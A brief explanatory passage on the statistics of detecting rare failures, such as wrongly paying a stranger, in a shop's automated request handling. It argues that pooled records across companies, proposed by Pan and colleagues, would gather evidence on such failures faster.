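The shop could test a programme's effect on common errors. If the shop's failure rate fell from 2% to 1%, it would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement with about 2,300 judged requests from before the change and 2,300 from after it. To have the same chance of detecting that a one in 100,000 risk of paying a stranger had halved, it would need about 4.7 million requests in each period, or 64 years' worth at 200 a day. Many companies could gather evidence about such failures sooner by pooling their records. Pan and colleagues call for a shared collection that includes exposure, software versions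 and repairs.
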